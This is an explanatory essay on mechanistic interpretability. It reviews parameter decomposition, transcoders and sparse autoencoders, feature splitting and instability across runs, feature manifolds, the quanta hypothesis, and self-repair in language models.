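Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer they had trained on general text. The 24 matrices they decomposed contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 subcomponents mattered for each token, or 2.1% of those in use. Those 205 contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the full matrices.

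The original model's average loss was 2.71 in natural-logarithm units (3.9 bits). The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on and only the remainder left out. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random masks, which leave the unimportant parts at half strength on average, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training.

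The researchers compare these percentages favourably with the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, especially since they replaced the whole model and not just one layer. But the two models differ enormously in size and training, which the researchers partly acknowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

The decomposition did much worse against a determined opponent. The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. It was 0.83 after the opponent took 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. At 40, the altered model gives almost no probability to the original's predictions, even though the opponent changed only parts labelled unimportant. The third requirement is therefore only partly met.

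Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should have to fully meet the requirement that the network's answer stay the same whichever inactive parts an opponent removes. For example, a thousand inactive parts might each add a random disturbance of +0.01 or −0.01 to some score. Normally these nearly cancel, leaving about 0.3, but an opponent that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, enough to change the answer. To reduce this problem when they evaluate the method, the researchers make the opponent remove the same parts across a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tune its choice to the noise in one text. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

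### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders for the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, their weight decomposition increased the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained the decomposition to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the decomposition lost its advantage. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer then increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition.

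Those transcoders, however, performed much worse on the kind of input they weren't trained on. The researchers trained some on clean inputs, meaning the activations of the original model, and others on inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on clean inputs increased the loss by as little as 0.18 on such inputs, but by about 3 when errors could build up. Those trained on inputs with errors increased it by 0.32 when errors could build up, but by between 1.6 and 2.2 on clean inputs. The weight decomposition increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 across both settings.

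A good imitation of an MLP should work in both settings. The researchers conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. This is the paper's best evidence for dividing the weights instead of imitating the layers, although it applies less to transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time.

To compare how interpretable the parts are, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which one part was active and one text on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders. The subcomponents also show much less *feature splitting*, the tendency of larger dictionaries to break one feature into several narrower ones.

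### What the subcomponents do

Parameter decomposition adds most to the older methods in the study of attention. Attention layers are divided into *heads*, which work in parallel, and researchers have usually studied one head at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents span several heads.

A head decides how much one token should draw on an earlier one by calculating a score from two matrices, the *query* matrix for the current token and the *key* matrix for the earlier one. Once both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs. If *x* stands for the activations at the current token and *y* for those at the earlier one, each pair contributes

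(v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y).

The outer factors are the readings of the query and key subcomponents. The middle factor measures how well the two match, and in this model it also depends on the distance between the tokens. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

One pair is active on nearly every token and matches best at short distances. It seems to direct attention to the last few tokens. When the researchers removed its query half, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Because the mechanism spans several heads, studying a single head would have revealed only part of it.

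Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds just as strongly in "she is" as in "there is", but it usually affects the output only after words like "it" or "there", because it has no matching key otherwise. The paper therefore distinguishes between whether a subcomponent is active and whether it is important.

The researchers also drew attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" with all the others removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next position, and two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely after it. With only those six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

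The six subcomponents can produce the word on their own, but they don't fully explain how the model produces it. When the opponent was allowed to switch other parts back on, the probability of the word fell below 0.0005. A search that took the opponent into account kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the opponent could reduce the probability to 0.443. The model normally contains many other parts that make different words more likely, and something has to counteract them. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many small circuits in the earlier literature are misleading for the same reason, since most researchers removed the rest of the network all at once.

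Closing a bracket takes about as many parts. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and 158 subcomponents contribute. Removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046. The model then gave higher probabilities to other closing marks such as ")", so it still had the information that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. The earlier examples had a single component for closing brackets, whereas this model has many small ones, some for angle brackets alone and some for brackets, quotation marks and lists in general.

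### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a working part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. The researchers found several subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They changed the direction that one of these subcomponents writes so that it strongly favoured the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

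The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that learns a small correction to the weights from examples. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the neighbouring text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The experiment shows that a person can edit a model by understanding one of its parts, but this was an easy edit, since the researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them.

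*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an online post, proposes allowing training only to strengthen or weaken a few existing subcomponents that seem relevant to the task. Anyone could then see what training had changed by reading the list of adjusted subcomponents.

### Larger models

The test model is tiny by current standards. The method's developers describe it as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, but this is a forecast. The paper lists several things that may need improvement first, including the opponent and the helper network.

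Methods based on activations are easier to apply to large models because they only require researchers to run the model and record its activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking. That model has a trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the model whose weights Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. However, researchers still have to train a dictionary on the recorded activations, and that dictionary would not divide the model's weights.

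### Training a network to come apart

Researchers could also train a network whose parts were already nearly separate, instead of splitting an ordinary one. Liu did this with very small networks by penalizing long connections. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did it with transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

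Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so a person can follow them. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In the first layer, one neuron detected quotation marks and another detected their type. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. These two steps form a complete algorithm, which is much easier to read than the 158 subcomponents for an angle bracket.

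The researchers compared sparse models with ordinary ones that had a similar loss. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could while the model still did the task well. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Bushnaq and colleagues' warning about removing everything outside the circuit at once may apply here, although in a network with so few connections, other parts have fewer ways to affect the result unnoticed.

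Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because chips are built to multiply full matrices. They also found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Understanding a sparse model doesn't explain an ordinary model that does the same task, because the two may use different algorithms. The researchers have begun training sparse models linked layer by layer to an existing model, so that a change to one can be carried over to the other.

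### Is any of these a quantum?

None of the five methods finds objects that are clearly quanta, meaning indivisible modules that a model either has or lacks.

A gradient cluster is a set of predictions, so at best it shows where a quantum is used. A sparse autoencoder feature is something the model represents, and it could serve many skills. A transcoder feature is a step in a computation, but it belongs to the replacement, not the original model. The circuits in OpenAI's sparse models look most like quanta, since each carries out a recognisable skill from beginning to end. However, the researchers started with a list of skills and looked for the circuit behind each, so their results don't show that the whole model is made of such circuits.

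A subcomponent is part of the model's actual weights, and researchers can measure how often it matters, which is close to how often it is used. But it is usually much smaller than a skill. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for combining subcomponents that matter on the same tokens into larger components, which might be better candidates for skills. However, they rarely used this method and did not tune it carefully.

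The figures also fit badly with the simplest version of the quanta model, in which each prediction depends on one quantum and the use frequencies add up to 1. In the test model, the corresponding frequencies of the subcomponents add up to 205. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components would reduce this sum, but the reduction would have to be very large before most predictions depended on a single component.

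All five methods also examine a network at one moment, usually after training, so they can't show whether it learned its components suddenly. Parameter decomposition could be extended to do so. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update as a change to existing subcomponents or the creation of new ones. Researchers could also check copies of a model saved during training to see when each subcomponent begins to matter. If most subcomponents became important within a short time, and the losses on the tokens they help predict dropped at the same moment, that would support the quanta hypothesis in a way that loss curves alone can't.

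## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

According to premise 3, researchers can find a network's components, and there is a fact about which ones they are. A decomposition can succeed in three ways, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. It is *useful* if it helps researchers predict or change what the network does. It is *reproducible* if other methods, or other runs of the same method, produce the same parts. It is *faithful* if its parts match how the network computes.

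Usefulness is easier to show than reproducibility or faithfulness. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed how Claude described itself, and it would have done so even if no other dictionary contained the same feature. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since every run of a method might have the same bias. But if equally good runs produce different lists of parts, at most one of those lists can be the correct one.

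### One feature becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023, researchers found an example of feature splitting in which a small sparse autoencoder had one feature for base64 text and a larger one had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

A larger dictionary that only split the features of a smaller one would give the same description in more detail, so the two wouldn't conflict. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries do anything besides split features. They define *canonical* units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into further ones).

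They used eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. If the smaller autoencoder then reproduced the activations better, it had been missing information, whereas if it did worse, the added features duplicated information it already had. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features mostly improved the smallest autoencoder, so it was incomplete. The same was true at each doubling up to 12,288 features.

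Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests merging instead of splitting. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The autoencoder's penalty on total strength favours the nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, their total strength is 2, but a single direction halfway between them reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

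To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 features from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the features may not be just combinations of these parts.

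Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They leave open whether another method could find canonical units.

### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. In one test, each autoencoder had 32,768 features and described the output of one MLP in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

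Because a dictionary has no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair the features so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible. They did this once for the directions the features read and once for the directions they write. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. This is a demanding test even though it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, because random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

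"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that two sparse autoencoders trained on a Pythia model, differing only in their random seed, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Runs agreed more after longer training and less with larger dictionaries. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many of the others also had a clear meaning, so any single run misses some meaningful features.

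In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what fails to recur by training 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the directions that features write, and a feature could match any feature in the other run. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. A larger share of features recurred than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differed.

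Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were also active less than half as often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might learn (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular to one another. Either set can describe every point in the space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other. The two runs would therefore have no features in common by the 0.7 test, even though their features cover the same space.

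Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. So a feature that recurs is better evidence that the model has learned something than one that is easy to describe. But stability also depends partly on the method. An older type of autoencoder had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, while the main type captured 89%.

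### Features that form a circle

Sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found features that need at least two dimensions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Saturday. A circle suits this task because adding two days means turning two sevenths of a full circle from any starting day.

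Neither coordinate of the circle means much alone. If Monday is at the far right, Tuesday and Sunday are equally far to the right, one above the centre and one below. A researcher who found only the horizontal direction would see a feature that has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, and might never realise that it helps represent the days of the week. Researchers call such curved arrangements *feature manifolds*.

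In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reproduce every point exactly. If the circle has radius 1, the total strength of the directions used for a point averages 1.27. This average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced directions and to 1.006 with 24. Because training penalizes total strength, it favors adding more directions, each active on a shorter stretch of the circle, an arrangement called *tiling*. The circle has no natural boundaries between these stretches, so turning all 24 directions by five degrees would give an equally good dictionary.

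Something similar happens in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that its representation of years was spread over many features. Some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. They argue that a single feature gives only a narrow view of the concept, and that runs may disagree because they divide the same curve into features differently. They could partly recover the curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This also revealed a curve they hadn't been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the grouping a workaround, because features that serve several curves make it unreliable.

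Tiling could also waste most of a large dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice about where the next direction would lower the loss most. Suppose the most common feature is a manifold with use frequency *p*₁, and *n* directions reduce the loss on it to n^(−β). One more direction then lowers the average loss by about

p₁ β n^(−(1+β)).

If the other features are ordinary ones whose frequencies follow the power law of the quanta model, then using the direction for feature number *i* would instead lower the loss by about

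p₁ i^(−(1+α)).

The autoencoder should keep tiling the manifold until the two gains are equal. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary of 100 million directions would use about 97 million on the one manifold and learn only about 3 million features. The simulation also found about 3 million.

They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this badly. The result depends on the loss falling slowly as directions are added, which happened when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it probably does in real models, adding directions stopped helping once there were about two per dimension. The dictionaries they examined for a Gemma model also contained few of the nearly parallel directions that heavy tiling would produce.

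Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. Times of day didn't fill the gaps between days. Neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, but mentioning an hour shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant words such as "very rainy" did. Moving the activations halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. However, predictions changed more smoothly when the researchers intervened at a late layer.

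If the model represents the days of the week as just seven separate states, a dictionary with one feature per day describes them quite well, but it leaves out their circular order, which the model needs for calendar arithmetic.

### Several explanations of one tiny network

These disagreements might come from faults in sparse autoencoders. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided those faults in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

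The researchers first looked for circuits that could do the whole task without the rest of the network. They found many that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. For example, a circuit that computes XOR of two inputs, A and B, might have two neurons. The first holds the sum of the inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The second holds 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives XOR. If a researcher takes any sum above 0 to mean "yes", the first neuron computes "A or B", and the last step combines this with the second neuron. If the researcher takes only a sum of 1 to mean "yes", the first neuron has already computed XOR, and the last step passes it on. Both interpretations are correct for all four possible inputs.

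Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its variables. For instance, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both". To test whether some neurons represent "A or B", one can run the network on the inputs 1 and 0 while setting those neurons to the values they have when both inputs are 0. If the neurons do represent "A or B", the output should change from 1 to 0. The researchers tried two algorithms, and each passed this kind of test perfectly in several places in the network.

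Some of this variety may be real redundancy. If a network contains two circuits that can each compute XOR, the correct description includes both. Testing circuits in isolation is also lenient. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six subcomponents could produce "her", although the model's normal computation involved many more. A stricter test might rule out some of the candidates. A task with only four possible inputs also gives researchers very little evidence for choosing between explanations. Language models provide far more evidence but also allow vastly more candidate explanations.

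### A count that stays the same

Parameter decomposition is less prone to feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition of the small language model with limits ranging from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither accuracy nor the number that mattered per token changed much. They counted these with a different criterion from the one that gave about 10,000 for the main decomposition. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, whether they were given 4,000 or 32,000.

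The rule that excludes a lookup table also prevents the method from splitting one part into several. If the method replaced one part with ten copies, each reserved for a different kind of text, switching on the nine copies it treats as unimportant for a given text would make the output up to ten times too large. Sparse autoencoders aren't tested this way, because their unused features are always off.

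This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents isn't just a result of how many the researchers allowed for. It doesn't show that two runs find the *same* 7,000. Testing that would require matching subcomponents across seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did for features.

Faithfulness is harder still to establish. Parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, but nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so its results there can't be checked the same way. The result also depends on how the method measures simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their measure is the best one. They call parts that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

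### Different levels and different questions

A network may not have a single correct decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against what it calls the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct level. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, but ion channels can explain the firing itself. In the same way, one base64 feature and the three narrower features it splits into could both be correct. Feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that one level must be the right one.

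They also point out that a mechanistic explanation starts from a particular behaviour. A researcher who asks why a model answered "Austin" will pick out its features for Texas, while one who asks why it answered in English will pick out different parts of the same computation. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

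I find this convincing for dictionaries of different sizes, but it doesn't cover all the evidence.

The autoencoders in the seed experiments had the same size, data and purpose, so a difference of level can't explain why they disagreed. Méloux and colleagues held the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed and still found conflicting explanations. Someone who accepts several decompositions even in these cases can keep the first half of premise 3, that researchers can find components worth studying. But they have to give up the second half, that there is a fact about which components the network has.

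### What non-uniqueness costs

Physicists can also describe two atoms joined by springs with different variables, using either the atoms' positions or the sum and difference of those positions. Each description converts exactly into the other and predicts the same motion after any push, so physicists don't need to ask which is correct. Two sparse autoencoders can't be converted exactly into each other, since each fails to reproduce a different part of the activations. Strengthening a feature in one may also have no exact equivalent in the other. When the two predict different results, researchers can run the model to see which is right. Otherwise, they can use whichever is more convenient.

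For many practical purposes, it matters little if a network has more than one valid decomposition. Someone who wants to change how a model completes emoticons needs only one part that works, rather than a complete list of the model's parts.

Variation between training runs is a much bigger problem if the aim is to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. Their nine Pythia runs produced over 100,000 features that each appeared in only one run, so a search through a single dictionary would have missed most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features have little effect on average, which is only partly reassuring. A feature that matters on one input in a million hardly changes the average loss, but it might be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

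The quanta hypothesis also depends on a definite list, because it includes claims about how often each item is used. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly frequency of use fell from the most common feature to the rarest in two dictionaries for a Gemma model. The exponent was −0.74 with 16,000 features and −0.57 with 32,000. The quanta hypothesis requires an exponent below −1, which neither dictionary showed, though features need not be quanta. Because the exponent changed when the dictionary doubled in size, it can't be a property of the network alone.

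## Whether components can be studied one at a time

Even with a correct list of components, researchers can explain a network part by part only if each component does much the same thing whatever the others are doing. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon called a system with this property *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak.

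Simon's example is heat in a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every minute, while a difference between two rooms halves every 100 minutes. After ten minutes, the difference between the cubicles has shrunk about a thousandfold, but the difference between the rooms has shrunk by only 7%. For those ten minutes, someone can study one room and ignore the others. Over a whole day, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

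According to premise 4, only a few components act on any one input, and they interact weakly, so the network is nearly decomposable. The usual test is to remove a component and see what stops working.

### Two ways for single removals to mislead

Suppose a model has two components that can each supply the capital of France. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 99% if at least one of them is in place, and 1% if both are removed. A researcher who removed each one separately would see no change and conclude that neither contributes to the answer.

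The opposite error occurs with XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs are random, someone who knows only one of them will guess the output correctly half the time. Removing either input therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing both lowers it no further. The two separate losses add up to 100 percentage points, twice the loss from removing both.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that removing components one at a time can be misleading. They simulated the chip that ran early Atari video games and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one by one to see whether each of three games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them affected none of the games, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three. The rest stopped only one or two, because each transistor does a tiny part of some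 general operation, such as addition, and only some games need that part. A researcher might mistake one that stopped only Donkey Kong for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Engineers understand this chip very well by dividing it into modules such as registers and an adder. The result is therefore a warning about the experiment's method, not evidence that the chip has no separable parts.

### Redundant and synergistic information

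Information theory gives a way to tell the Paris case from the XOR case. In XOR, A alone carries 0 bits about the answer, B alone carries 0 bits, and the pair carries 1 bit. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts:

information from the pair = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

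Redundant information is available from either of two sources, A and B, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. A by itself provides the redundant information plus the information unique to A, and likewise for B.

That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information the sources carry alone. If A and B are copies of a random answer, each carries 1 bit and so does the pair, and all of it is redundant. In XOR the smaller amount is 0, so the whole bit is synergistic. Many cases are a mix of the two. If the answer is 1 only when both inputs are 1, each input alone carries 0.31 bits and the pair carries 0.81, which the rule divides into 0.31 redundant bits and 0.5 synergistic ones.

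This rule treats two independent coin flips as sharing 0.31 bits, which is odd. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that the rule can overstate redundancy and that no rule has every property researchers want. The equations imply that overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Riedl and Rosas still propose synergy as a test of emergence from interaction, in which a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the parts jointly carry information about it that they don't carry separately.

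By this test, parity is as emergent as a task can be, because knowing only one or two of the three bits in a parity subtask gives no information about the answer. Yet under the quanta hypothesis, each of those subtasks was a single quantum.

The two ideas are compatible because the synergy is between the input bits, whereas the quantum is the mechanism that combines them. In XOR, we can replace B with a new variable S that is 1 when A and B differ and 0 otherwise. A and S together still determine B, so no information is lost. But S alone now determines the output, so the synergy is zero. This change of variables serves the same purpose as replacing the positions of atoms with waves in the spring chain. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the choice of parts "is not given by the theory". Synergy between a network's neurons would show that neurons are poor units to study one at a time, but other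 units may be better.

### A synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between the attention heads of several language models. They gave the models prompts ranging from grammar correction to writing dialogue, and recorded the overall size of each head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much the current sizes revealed about later ones, and how much of that information was redundant or synergistic. In one model, they studied *experts*, subnetworks that run on only some tokens, instead of attention heads.

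Heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, while heads near the input and output were relatively redundant. This pattern appeared gradually during training and was absent in a model with random weights. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on maths problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered scores the least.

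These results fit the idea that important computations depend on many heads working together, but the measure is crude. It uses the size of each head's output and ignores the content. The analysis covers only pairs of heads and leaves out the MLPs, which hold much of a model's knowledge. It also ranks heads relative to one another, so some would rank as most synergistic even in a network with very little synergy. And because synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the removal experiment may partly show that middle layers matter more, for whatever reason. Removing the same number of redundant heads from the same layers would be a better comparison.

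Bar-Ilan University's *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) summarises findings by the physicist Ido Kanter. Single nodes in a trained language model carry information about the overall task, and several nodes together achieve more than the sum of what each can do alone. But Kanter also found that nodes specialise as the model learns, which makes studying them separately more promising.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It describes training networks on sequences from artificial sources that consist of several independent factors. A network could represent every combination of factors, which would take 242 dimensions, or represent each factor separately, which would take only 10. (Five factors with three states each would give these numbers, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.) The networks learned to represent the factors separately.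 Some of them had enough room for all 242 dimensions, so a lack of room can't be the only reason. But these sources were built from independent factors, and it is unclear how much of language has that structure.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Language models often behave like the model with two sources for "Paris". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. The study disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the one it gave on a different prompt, then measured the *logit* of the model's preferred next token. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

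Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. Later MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. This *self-repair* is surprising because no parts of the model were switched off during training, so it had no obvious reason to learn to compensate.

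McGrath and colleagues also found that, apart from the layer that compensated, the attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before, which favours premise 4. They describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled", which is close to what Simon meant. But they caution that the compensating layer may also have replaced information that later layers needed, in which case those layers only look independent.

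Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

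Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before computing the logits, a model rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total activation slightly smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Magnifying a logit of 15 by 2% adds 0.3, enough to explain all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

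True backups are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2. After text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of this prediction. The logit of "Mary" is on average 2.57 higher than that of "John", and removing all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

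Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact network can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, since neither does anything while the network is intact. In GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, they remove the three main heads and measure which of the other 141 become more important. A known backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. But a researcher must already know which heads to remove, and there are 487,344 possible groups of three.

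### Backups or brakes?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of self-repair. Suppose one neuron raises the score of the right answer by 1, and a later neuron always lowers it by 0.3 times whatever the first one adds. Together they raise it by 0.7. If a researcher removes the first neuron, the score falls by 0.7 instead of 1. The later neuron seems to compensate for the loss, but it is following the same rule as before, and it subtracts nothing because the first neuron no longer adds anything.

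To look for such rules, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the strength of the early signal, instead of deleting it, in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. Components also tended to respond more strongly when the model's weights connected them more strongly to the source of the signal.

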